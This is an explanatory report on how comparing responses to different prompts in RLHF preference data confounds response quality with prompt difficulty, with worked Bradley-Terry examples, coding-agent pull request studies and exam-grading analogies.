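# Prompt confounding in pairwise preference data: why comparing responses to different prompts measures prompt difficulty

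## Preference labels, reward models and what a prompt contributes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgments of their output. Developers use it when they cannot write down what makes an answer good but can ask someone which of two answers is better. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers use a large set of these labels to train a reward model, a second program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The prompt is everything the language model received before it responded: the request, any system instruction and any earlier conversation.

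In most preference datasets, each label compares two responses to the same prompt, called a same-prompt pair. An annotator can also compare responses to two different prompts, called a cross-prompt pair. Suppose one user asks which planet is closest to the sun and gets the response "mercury, pretty sure, its the hottest one too". The planet is right, but Venus is hotter, and the punctuation is careless. Another user asks why the Bronze Age kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed. The response sets out the evidence for drought and seaborne raids and notes what historians still dispute, but it leaves out earthquakes and the breakdown of trade. An annotator sees both prompts and both responses and has to pick the better response.

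A preference label records only which response won, so we can learn little from it without the annotator's reasons. If she picks the Mercury response, she may have thought that it at least answers the question, while the Bronze Age response omits half the causes. But the Mercury response is a poor answer to its prompt, because almost any current language model can name the planet, and most would do it without the blunder. If she picks the Bronze Age response, she may have rewarded its care, or she may find ancient history more interesting than planets.

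In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected preference labels for responses to different prompts and asked some annotators to explain their choices. In one pair, the first prompt asked why a dog without fleas kept scratching, and the response suggested dry skin and a bath. The second prompt asked for chili recipes, and the response claimed no cooking experience. Each response had already lost to another response to the same prompt. The dog response won this comparison, and the explanation given was that it answered its question while the chili response did not. Prompt difficulty explains little here, since a chili recipe is an easy request. A cross-prompt label can therefore reflect the responses, the prompts, or both.

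### From a prompt to a trained model

In the usual process, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers give a prompt to a language model that already follows instructions. They sample responses by running the model repeatedly on that prompt, and the responses differ because the model chooses each next word partly at random. An annotator then compares the responses. *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without ties. With either scale, developers commonly keep only which response the annotator preferred. In a long conversation, the annotator normally judges only the last reply, and all the earlier turns are part of the prompt. Two replies to the same closing question after different conversations are therefore a cross-prompt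 pair.

Even when two responses answer the same prompt, a preference label shows only that one was preferred to the other. Lambert points out that both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that annotators work under time pressure, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that a false answer can win a comparison because of its length or confident tone.

Developers usually build the reward model by taking a language model and fitting a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number. The input is the prompt and the response together, so the reward model can base part of its score on the prompt alone.

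The finished reward model has two main uses. In best-of-n, the developer samples n responses to one prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, leaving the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score only approximates what people want and optimizing hard for it tends to exploit its errors.

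### The Bradley-Terry model

Scores have to come from choices somehow. The standard method goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and sports analysts have long ranked teams with it. Each item $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ can be any number, the formula becomes

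$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

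Some values help in reading score gaps later on.

| Score gap | Probability that the higher-scored response wins | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Training widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, with a push equal in strength to the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred. A pair hardly changes the parameters if the chosen response already scores 3 points higher, but the push is about twenty times stronger if it scores 3 points lower.

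Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which people's choices follow this curve. Every response to a prompt has a fixed true score. Each annotator perceives that score plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the higher perceived score. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, with the same spread for every prompt and every pair of responses. Under these assumptions, 73% means that about 73 in 100 annotators drawn at random would choose the first response.

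Sun and colleagues also note that reward modeling has far fewer comparisons per item than sports-style ranking. On a public leaderboard they cite, 130 language models were compared in more than 1.7 million pairwise matches, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison. One win or loss is far too little to determine its score, so the estimate must also rely on comparisons of other texts with similar features, including features of their prompts.

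The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, cautions against treating a raw score as an absolute measure of value. The formula also has no term for the prompt. Its two items can be responses to the same prompt or to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues find no theoretical requirement to use the same one.

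### Prompt effect and response quality

To see what enters a cross-prompt choice, it helps to split the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$r(x,y) = m(x) + q(x,y)$$

The $r$ on the left is the underlying score that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and a trained reward model estimates it. The prompt effect, $m(x)$, is the average judged quality of the responses that a given source produces for prompt $x$. It is low for hard prompts and high for easy ones. Response quality, $q(x,y)$, is how much better or worse response $y$ is than that average. The planet question has a high $m$ because most responses to it are fine, and the careless response has a negative $q$. The Bronze Age question has a lower $m$, and the careful response to it has a positive $q$.

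Subtract one score from the other and the gap that drives the annotator's choice comes apart into two brackets:

$$r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2) = [m(x_1)-m(x_2)] + [q(x_1,y_1)-q(x_2,y_2)]$$

The first bracket is zero when both responses answer the same prompt. If the prompts differ, the label depends on the sum of the two brackets. In the planet example the brackets have opposite signs, so the response favored by the bracket with the larger magnitude is more likely to win.

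A comparison is confounded when something other than what one wants to measure differs between the two sides and also affects the result. If one runner covers ten kilometres uphill and another covers ten on the flat, their times reflect both fitness and gradient, however accurately they are recorded. Having both run the same course would remove the effect of gradient. Similarly, a preference label can be confounded even if the annotator judged exactly as the instructions asked.

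The value of $m(x)$ depends on the source of the responses, because a prompt can be harder for one language model than for another. A proof that a small model cannot complete may be routine for a large one. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) estimates the formal counterpart of the prompt effect, the expected score of one model's responses to one prompt, by averaging the scores of 32 sampled responses. It does this separately for each of five models. Its goal is to send each prompt to the model that should do best on it, which would make no sense if a prompt were equally difficult for every model.

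So a text's total score is the same whoever wrote it, but its split between $m$ and $q$ depends on which model's responses are averaged. The same text may have a positive $q$ against a weak model's average and a negative $q$ against a strong model's. Sampling settings also shift the average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) estimated prompt averages from separately generated responses in *Poolwise*, and they concede that none of their sets of responses isolates a pure prompt component. Anyone who reports that a prompt is "hard" should therefore name the model whose responses were averaged.

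Factors other than difficulty can also raise or lower $m(x)$. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing a response to "how to cook fried rice?" with a response to "how to steal my neighbor's wifi?". Neither request has to be especially hard to answer, but they expect annotators to favor one response because only the second prompt asks for something harmful. They suggest pairing only prompts that resemble each other. A subject's appeal or stakes could also affect ratings. For example, annotators might be stricter about omissions in an answer to a medical question than in an answer to a question about films. "Prompt difficulty" is therefore shorthand for the whole prompt effect, and a cross-prompt label can be heavily confounded even when both prompts are easy.

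### Two questions for one score

Whether any of this does harm depends on how the developer uses the score. In best-of-n, the developer uses it to choose the best of several responses to one prompt. A developer may also score responses to many prompts, pool them, and keep the highest-scoring ones as training data, a procedure called pooled selection in this report.

Lambert illustrates the two with a small table of scores, for five prompts with four responses each.

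| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Keeping the best response to each prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the best five overall gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, with two responses from prompt 3 and none from prompt 5. Adding 0.35 to every score for prompt 5 leaves the best response to each prompt unchanged but changes the overall selection. Two responses to prompt 5 replace the two that scored 0.7, leaving none from prompt 1. A constant added to the score of every response to one prompt is a prompt offset, and the Bradley-Terry loss on same-prompt pairs does not determine it.

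For best-of-n, the difference in $m$ between the planet question and the Bronze Age question is a nuisance, because no one has to choose between responses to different questions. Pooled selection chooses among responses to different prompts, so a developer who wants the best responses regardless of prompt has reason to keep the prompt effect in the score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report that subtracting prompt averages usually made the selected responses worse.

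## How the prompt gets into the label

The label on a cross-prompt comparison depends only on the total gap, $(m_1-m_2)+(q_1-q_2)$, where the first difference comes from the prompts and the second from the responses. Suppose the first response leads by 1 point. Its prompt could be 3 points easier and the response itself 2 points worse, the prompts could be equally easy and the response 1 point better, or its prompt could be 4 points harder and the response 5 points better. The first response wins 73% of the time in each case, so one label cannot separate the two differences.

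More annotators on the same pair would not settle which case it is. A thousand of them would establish the 73%, and so the 1-point gap, but their choices would fit every way of splitting that gap between the prompts and the responses equally well. It would help to have the annotators also compare another response to the first prompt with the same response to the second. If this one trails by 1 point, the 2-point difference between the two results must come from the responses, because the prompts are the same in both comparisons. Cross-prompt labels therefore carry information about response quality, but extracting it takes several comparisons that share prompts and enough annotators to measure each gap, and preference datasets rarely have either.

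### An easy prompt against a hard one

Suppose an easy prompt has $m=+2$ and a hard one has $m=-1$. Each prompt has a careful response, with $q=+1$, and a sloppy one, with $q=-1$. The careful and sloppy responses score 3 and 1 on the easy prompt, and 0 and −2 on the hard one.

Real prompts can shift all their responses in roughly this way. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, sorted 1,500 instructions by clarity, completeness and similar criteria, sampled several responses to each from one small language model, and scored them with a reward model. Both the best and the worst responses scored higher for the well-written instructions. The groups contained different tasks, so clarity may not explain the whole shift, but the result illustrates that $m$ covers more than difficulty.

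When both responses answer the same prompt, $m$ cancels and the careful one leads by 2 points. It wins 88% of the time, on the easy prompt and the hard one alike. Now set the careful response to the hard prompt against the sloppy response to the easy one. The scores are 0 and 1, so the careful response wins only 27% of the time. There are four ways to set an easy-prompt response against a hard-prompt response:

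| Response to the easy prompt | Response to the hard prompt | Gap | Easy-prompt response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful (3) | careful (0) | 3 | 95.3% |
| careful (3) | sloppy (−2) | 5 | 99.3% |
| sloppy (1) | careful (0) | 1 | 73.1% |
| sloppy (1) | sloppy (−2) | 3 | 95.3% |

Imagine someone who has to guess the labels without reading any responses, and who always bets on the easy prompt. If the four combinations are equally common, her bets succeed at a rate of

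$$\frac{95.3+99.3+73.1+95.3}{4} \approx 91\%$$

A second guesser knows how good each response is for its prompt, but nothing about the prompts. He bets on the careful response and tosses a coin when the two are equally good. The coin gives him 50% in the first and last rows, and in the third row his bet usually loses:

$$\frac{50+99.3+26.9+50}{4} \approx 57\%$$

Part of the difference comes from the rows where the responses are equal in quality, so picking the better one is a random guess. In the two rows where quality differs, picking the better response is right 63% of the time, while picking the response to the easy prompt is right 86% of the time.

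These figures depend on the prompts differing by 3 points while the responses differ by at most 2. If the prompts differ by only 1 point, at +0.5 and −0.5, the careful response to the hard prompt beats the sloppy response to the easy one 73% of the time, and both guessers are right 67% of the time.

The labels in the original example are good evidence about total scores. Annotators favor the higher-scoring response in 91% of the cross-prompt pairs, against 88% when a careful and a sloppy response share a prompt, because the gaps across prompts are wider on average. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that if the scores on each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, and annotators order wide gaps more reliably than narrow ones, then cross-prompt labels match the order of the total scores at least as often as same-prompt labels do. But the total includes $m$, so the extra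 agreement doesn't help a developer who wants to know which response was better for its prompt.

### When the label mostly measures the prompt

The example has only two prompts and two kinds of response. A more general answer needs a measure of how much prompts differ compared with the responses to each of them. The between-prompt share, $p$, is the fraction of the variance in scores that lies between prompts:

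$$p = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)+\mathrm{Var}(q)}$$

In the example, the two values of $m$ each lie 1.5 points from their average, so the variance of $m$ is 2.25. The variance of $q$ is 1, so $p$ is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69.

Now let $m$ and $q$ be independent and Gaussian (each follows a bell curve). Sun and colleagues use a similar set-up, with a separate bell curve for the responses to each prompt. Suppose we draw two prompts at random and one response to each, and the annotator always picks the response with the higher total score. How often does the response with the higher $q$ win?

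One can work this out with a picture. Plot each pair as a point, with the quality difference $q_1-q_2$ on the horizontal axis and the prompt difference $m_1-m_2$ on the vertical axis, each in units of its own standard deviation. The points then scatter evenly in every direction around the origin. The vertical axis separates the pairs in which the first response is better for its prompt from those in which the second is. A slanted line, also through the origin, separates the pairs that the first response wins from those it loses. Label and quality disagree only in the two wedges between these lines. If the lines meet at an angle θ, the wedges contain a fraction θ/π of all pairs. The cosine of θ equals the correlation between the quality difference and the total difference, which is $\sqrt{1-p}$. So the label agrees with the sign of the quality difference with probability

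$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{1-p}}{\pi}$$

Swapping $m$ and $q$ gives the chance that the label agrees with the sign of the prompt difference, with $\sqrt{p}$ in place of $\sqrt{1-p}$.

| Between-prompt share $p$ | Label agrees with quality difference | Label agrees with prompt difference | Agreement with quality, noisy annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 75% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 67% | 73% |
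| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 67% | 83% | 65% |

The two noise-free columns cross at $p=0.5$. Above that value, a cross-prompt label is a better guide to which prompt was easier (or more appealing, or better written) than to which response was better for its prompt, and below it the reverse holds. The claim that cross-prompt comparisons measure prompt difficulty is therefore fairly accurate for a pool with $p$ around 0.75 but overstated at 0.25. Even at $p=0.05$, about 7% of noise-free labels go to the worse response. In real data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report that 49% of the variance in log Reddit vote counts lay between posts, which is close to the crossing point. Vote counts also depend on how many people saw a post, so they are a rough stand-in for judged quality.

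The share $p$ depends on the pool of prompts and responses. It will tend to be higher in a pool that mixes spelling questions with research-level proofs than in a pool of spelling questions alone, and a developer who pairs only similar prompts reduces the part of the prompt effect that reaches the labels. The formula also assumes that responses vary equally on every prompt. By definition $q$ averages zero on each prompt, so it cannot be correlated with $m$, but its spread may differ from prompt to prompt. Almost every response to a trivial question may be fine, while responses to a hard one range from excellent to useless. Labels that compare responses to two trivial questions from different subjects could then mostly reflect the subjects, even if $p$ for the whole pool is low.

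The last column allows for annotators who do not always pick the higher score. If their errors also follow a bell curve, noise enters the formula the same way as extra variance between prompts. The column assumes enough noise for annotators to choose the better response in 75% of same-prompt pairs, which is plausible because Sun and colleagues calculate between 67% and 84% for a range of annotator skill and response variety. With this much noise, going from $p=0$ to $p=0.5$ lowers agreement by 5 percentage points, compared with 25 points for noise-free labels. So confounding by prompts may be hard to notice in a dataset whose labels are already noisy. All of these figures assume that annotators do not adjust for prompt difficulty. If they do, the prompt difference affects their labels less.

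### Random pairing and systematic pairing

How harmful the prompt effect is also depends on how the responses came to be paired.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer careful responses to sloppy ones. She pairs a careful response to one prompt with a sloppy response to the other, and randomly assigns the careful response to the easy prompt in half of the pairs and the hard prompt in the rest. The careful response wins 99% of the time when it answers the easy prompt and 27% when it answers the hard one. Overall it wins 63% of the time, compared with 88% when both responses answer the same prompt.

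These labels still favor careful responses, but less strongly, and collecting more of them helps. With three same-prompt labels, the majority favors the careful response about 96% of the time. It takes a little over forty randomly paired cross-prompt labels to do as well. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the 63% while ignoring the prompts also underestimates the difference in quality, giving a gap of 0.54 points when the true gap is 2. A reward model takes the prompts as input, so it may recover some of that difference.

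Random pairing therefore dilutes the signal, but systematic pairing can reverse it. For example, language model A might give the careful response to every prompt and model B the sloppy one, so that A wins 88% of the time when they answer the same prompt. If all of A's responses in the dataset answer the hard prompt and all of B's answer the easy one, A wins only 27% of the comparisons. With 100 labels, the developer would measure that win rate to within about 9 points. With 10,000, she would measure it to within about 1 point and be even more confident, wrongly, that B is the better model.

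The allocation need not be so extreme. Suppose A gets the hard prompt four times in five, B gets the easy prompt four times in five, and the developer pairs their responses at random. In 64% of pairs A has the hard prompt and B the easy one, in 4% it is the other way round, and in 32% both have the same prompt. A's overall win rate is

$$0.64\times 27\% + 0.04\times 99\% + 0.32\times 88\% \approx 49\%$$

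so the better model narrowly loses.

This example uses one value of $m$ per prompt for both models, which makes sense only if the same prompts tend to be hard for both. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by the average reward of sampled responses and finds that the ranking partly carries over from one language model to another.

The same thing can happen when users rate single responses. Suppose a user clicks "thumbs up" with probability $\sigma(r)$, where $r$ is the response's total score, and each model receives 1,000 prompts with the four-in-five split above.

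| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 191 of 200 (95%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 591 of 1,000 (59%) |
| Model B | 585 of 800 (73%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 609 of 1,000 (61%) |

A scores higher than B on both the easy and the hard prompts but lower overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, which *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) describes as a method being better in every case but worse overall. If both models had received the same mix of prompts, A's average could not have been lower than B's.

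Systematic pairing could also distort a reward model's training data. Suppose a developer builds preference pairs from a chat service's logs, and users take their hard questions to the careful model. Careful responses would then lose many comparisons because their prompts were harder, and a reward model trained on those pairs might learn to give careful responses lower scores.

### Do the stronger models get the harder prompts?

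People choose models according to the task. For its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations with its Claude models in February 2026. Paying users of Claude.ai used the Opus class, the company's most capable models at the time, for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks, compared with 45% of educational tasks. Opus's share also rose with the hourly wage of the workers who normally do a task. For each additional ten dollars, it rose by 1.5 percentage points on the website and by 2.8 points among developers who connect their own software to the models. Wages are only a rough guide to difficulty, but this kind of allocation could make a strong model look weak.

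Most of the evidence on whether the prompt affects the label comes from coding agents, which are language models that write changes to software and submit them as pull requests. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied 7,156 pull requests from five agents. Projects accepted 82% of documentation changes but 66% of new features. The agents also did different kinds of work. Bug fixes made up 42% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 53% of Claude Code's. Pinna and colleagues warn that an agent working mostly on documentation may look better than a more capable agent building complex features.

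Pinna and colleagues do not find a full reversal. The nearest case is between the agents Devin and Codex. Projects accepted 62% of Devin's pull requests overall and 78% of Codex's, but for changes to software tests Devin led 65% to 60%. Even this lead depends on which pull requests one counts. Pinna and colleagues kept only those that had drawn a review or comment from someone other than the creator. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, used 33,596 pull requests from the same collection without that filter and found that projects accepted 84% of Codex's test changes and 50% of Devin's.

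The counts that Rahman and colleagues publish let us estimate how much the task mix matters. If every agent had the same mix of tasks but kept its own acceptance rate for each type, Codex's overall acceptance rate would stay at 83%, Copilot's would stay at 43%, and no agent's would change by more than half a percentage point. The agents' task mixes do differ, but this hardly affects the ranking. However, a category such as "new feature" covers both trivial and very demanding work, and the calculation cannot detect whether one agent got the harder features.

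In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same 33,596 pull requests to test whether projects merge an agent's work more often when a commit message credits a co-author, usually a human. Overall, projects merged 54% of co-authored pull requests and 80% of the others. But within four of the five agents, projects merged the co-authored ones more often, by more than 30 percentage points for Copilot and Devin. The overall rates reversed this pattern because Codex supplied 65% of all the pull requests and had a high merge rate, but almost never listed a co-author.

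Yu and colleagues then compared each agent's pull requests within the same project, and Devin's advantage for co-authored work fell from 34 points to 2. For Copilot, many of the pull requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts with a single commit. Among Copilot pull requests with several commits, the difference within projects was 5 points and not statistically significant, though only 38 of them had no co-author, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Separating the agents had changed the sign of the result, and dividing the data further removed most of the remaining difference. Sorting prompts into "easy" and "hard" could leave the same problem, because the prompts within each group still differ.

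A better comparison takes the choice of model away from the user. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of the affected developers. She notes that if people save their hardest tasks for the strongest model, it may look less productive on almost any measure. So she compared all of the developers' pull requests from the periods with and without access, whichever model they had used, and adjusted for changes among developers who never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The stronger model did not look less productive in this comparison, but the measure was insensitive,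 because projects had merged 93% of these developers' pull requests even before Fable 5 was released, and in a sample Hua examined, authors had merged 95% of the pull requests themselves.

The allocation of prompts to models can also be fairly even. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors enter a prompt and vote between the responses of two anonymous models. Each vote compares responses to the same prompt, but some pairs of models could still get harder prompts than others. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) sorted the votes into 24 groups by difficulty, language, coding content and stage of the conversation, and found that pairs of related models and pairs of unrelated models already received similar prompts.

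When users choose the model themselves, a developer can adjust only for the differences in difficulty that she has recorded. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) give the example of a programmer whose project's difficulty may affect both which coding assistant he chooses and whether the resulting code works. In their analysis, no amount of logged data can correct for such unrecorded influences without some random assignment.

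Jin and Syrgkanis solve this by assigning models at random for a small number of requests and using the ratings to learn how to score an output. The developer then reruns every model on the same stored prompts and scores their outputs. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two steps are enough for a fair comparison under their assumptions, and that the large log only helps make the estimates more precise. The proof covers single exchanges. In a longer conversation, a user's reactions to one model's replies shape later prompts, so another model would not have received the same ones.

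## Whether annotators allow for difficulty

The calculations so far assume that annotators ignore how hard each prompt was, but a developer can ask them to allow for difficulty by judging which response better answers its own prompt. An annotator who did this perfectly would compare only response quality, and would pick the careful Bronze Age response over the careless Mercury one even if the Mercury question was much easier.

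In practice she may allow for some of the difference between the prompts and miss the rest. Let $k$ be the fraction of the prompt effect that she removes. The gap that drives her choice is then

$$(1-k)\,[m(x_1)-m(x_2)] + [q(x_1,y_1)-q(x_2,y_2)]$$

With $k=0$ the annotator judges the total score, and with $k=1$ she judges only how good each response is for its prompt. If $k$ is above 1, she allows too much for difficulty and favors responses to hard prompts.

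In the earlier example, the careful response to the hard prompt loses 3 points because of its prompt and gains 2 from its quality. If the annotator removes a fraction $k$ of that loss, the response leads by $3k-1$ points, so it wins more than half the time only if $k$ exceeds one third.

| Fraction removed, $k$ | Careful response to hard prompt beats sloppy response to easy prompt | Label agrees with quality difference, $p=0.5$ | Label agrees with quality difference, $p=0.75$ |
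|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 75% | 67% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 81% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 85% | 77% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 91% | 85% |
| 1 | 88% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns use the noise-free formula from the previous section, with the variance of $m$ multiplied by $(1-k)^2$. An annotator who removes half of each prompt effect leaves a quarter of its variance, so even a partial allowance for difficulty helps substantially. In a pool with $p=0.75$, the label is more informative about the prompts than about the responses only when $k$ is below about 0.42.

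The table also assumes that the annotator judges each prompt's difficulty correctly. To allow for a prompt's difficulty, she has to know how good responses to it usually are. If she overestimates one prompt's difficulty and underestimates another's, her errors affect the label as an extra prompt effect would, even if they average out to $k=1$.

### A study that asked the question

Bansal and colleagues asked annotators roughly this question. They used summaries of Reddit posts and replies to requests for help, the latter from a dialogue dataset released by Anthropic. Each prompt came with two responses, and they paired one of these, picked at random, with a response to a different prompt. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made 2,000 comparisons, some within a prompt and some across prompts, with two workers judging each pair. GPT-3.5, an early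 OpenAI chat model, made about 50,000 more. It judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed with the order.

The instructions told workers to decide "which response is better for the posed instruction", and gave the example that response A might summarize its paragraph better than response B summarizes a different one. A worker who followed this wording would have $k=1$. But the same page also told workers to select an instruction-response pair, and the buttons were labeled "Instruction A, Response A" and "Instruction B, Response B". A worker who went by the buttons could reasonably have voted for the instruction she found more worthwhile.

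The wording for GPT-3.5 was even looser. Bansal and colleagues write that they asked the model which response better answers its corresponding instruction. The prompt they print pairs each response with its instruction, but the question in it is only which response is better. The prompt lists accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as things to consider, and only the definition of accuracy refers to the instruction.

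How often did two people agree?

| | Same-prompt pairs | Cross-prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Requests for help | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| Average | 69.6% | 65.4% |

The averages here come from the four figures above them. Bansal and colleagues give the cross-prompt average as 68% in their text, but this does not match their table. Their overall average of 67.5% does match the table, so the 68% is probably a mistake. Agreement therefore fell by about 4 points when the prompts differed, rather than the 1.5 points implied by the 68%, and most of the drop was on the summaries.

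Even high agreement would not have shown that the workers allowed for difficulty, because two annotators who ignore it will often agree by both favoring the easy prompt. In the easy/hard example, two annotators with $k=0$ would agree on 85% of the cross-prompt pairs, while two with $k=1$ would agree on about 65%, because half of the pairs then contain equally good responses. The slight fall in agreement is some evidence against a large prompt effect that no worker corrected for. It is equally consistent with prompts of similar difficulty and with workers who tried to allow for difficulty but did so by different amounts.

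Bansal and colleagues draw more from two other results. When both responses had won on their own prompts, or both had lost, annotators still preferred one in 71% of cases and called a tie in 29%. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign of valid preferences that same-prompt comparisons don't reveal. Some of these preferences are surely valid, since two winning responses need not be equally good. But a difference between the prompts would also lead annotators to prefer one response, most reliably when they made no allowance for that difference.

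More surprisingly, when annotators compared a response that had won on its own prompt with one that had lost on its own, the earlier winner failed to win again in about 48% of cases. It lost in 19% and tied in 28% (the figures are rounded). Bansal and colleagues conclude that annotators' perceptions depend on the context of the comparison.

They may be right, but a single consistent scale of quality would also produce such reversals, because winning on a prompt means only beating one other response to it. If two equally easy prompts have two responses each and annotators never make a mistake, the winner on prompt 1 loses to the loser on prompt 2 whenever prompt 1 has the two worst of the four responses. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the worst two, so this happens 17% of the time. If quality is normally distributed and annotators choose the better response in 75% of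 same-prompt pairs, the rate doubles to 34%, still without any prompt effect.

The earlier winner lost just over a quarter of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. Ordinary noise could account for all of these reversals, but so could perfect annotators with $k=0$ and $p=0.5$, for whom the rate would be 27%. The match is rough because annotators probably called ties on the closest pairs, which are the most likely to reverse. Still, the reversals show neither that annotators were inconsistent nor whether they allowed for the prompt.

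One worker preferred the response about the scratching dog to the one that refused a chili recipe, and the worker's written explanation compared each response with its own request, as the instructions asked. When the chili response had lost to another response to the same prompt, the complaint was that it said it could not help with cooking and then said it had been programmed to answer questions about cooking. But the dog and chili pair could not reveal a failure to allow for difficulty, because the dog response was so much more useful that it would have won under almost any value of $k$.

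When two prompts are very different, it is unclear what fully allowing for difficulty would mean. Bansal and colleagues warn about comparing a fried-rice request with one about stealing wifi, but they don't say which way annotators would lean. If the response to the wifi request is a polite refusal, it is useless as an answer but may be the best possible response in terms of harmlessness, which the annotators' guidelines also covered. Telling annotators to consider how hard each request was would not help them choose between these standards.

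Models trained partly on GPT-3.5's cross-prompt labels did well in the same study, but that result does not determine $k$ either. Measuring $k$ requires tasks whose difference in difficulty is already known.

### Exam papers of unequal difficulty

Exam boards have long asked experienced examiners to allow for difficulty. If this year's exam is harder than last year's, the same mark should earn a better grade, and the examiners judge how much better.

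The classic evidence that examiners allow too little for difficulty comes from *Grade awarding judgements in differentiated examinations* (Good and Cresswell, 1988), which examined exams where pupils took easier or harder papers that led to the same grades. According to *The reliabilities of three potential methods of capturing expert judgement in determining grade boundaries* (Novakovic and Suto, 2010), Good and Cresswell restaged the meetings at which examiners set grade boundaries for French, history and physics GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about sixteen. A higher proportion of candidates generally reached each boundary on the easy papers than on the hard ones. Scharaschkin (2018), then research director at the exam board AQA, describes the "Good & Cresswell effect" as a tendency to compensate too little for a paper's demands.

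The result gives a direction but not a value of $k$. Good and Cresswell suspected that the result arose because the examiners, who were used to setting standards for a complete examination, carried those standards over to papers that tested only part of the syllabus.

More recent experiments at Cambridge Assessment allow a direct estimate of $k$. The researchers chose two exam papers that the same pupils had taken, so they could tell from the average marks how much harder one was. They then showed judges pairs of scripts, one from each paper, with the marks hidden, and asked which was better. From the choices they worked out the difference in marks at which the judges would pick either script equally often. This break-even difference would be zero if judges simply favored the script with more marks, and would equal the known difference between the papers if they allowed fully for difficulty.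 Dividing the break-even difference by the known difference gives $k$.

*Comparing the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining to statistical equating* (Benton, Cunningham and colleagues, 2020) used two English literature essay questions, one on a play by Priestley and one on a novel by Orwell. The 145 pupils who had written both essays scored 9.3 percentage points lower on Orwell. Six experienced markers each judged 50 pairs by asking "which is the better essay in response to the question?". They treated an Orwell essay as equal to a Priestley essay that had scored 11.9 percentage points higher (95% interval 6.8 to 17.0). That puts $k$ at about 1.3, with a range of roughly 0.7 to 1.8 if we treat the 9.3 points as exact. The data are consistent with either full correction or a moderate shortfall.

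This success may not show that judges allowed for difficulty. Essay marks depend on how strictly markers apply the scheme, and the two questions had different schemes, one out of 40 and the other out of 24. If the pupils wrote equally good essays on both books and the Orwell marking was stricter, a judge could get the right answer by comparing the essays as they stood, without allowing for the question.

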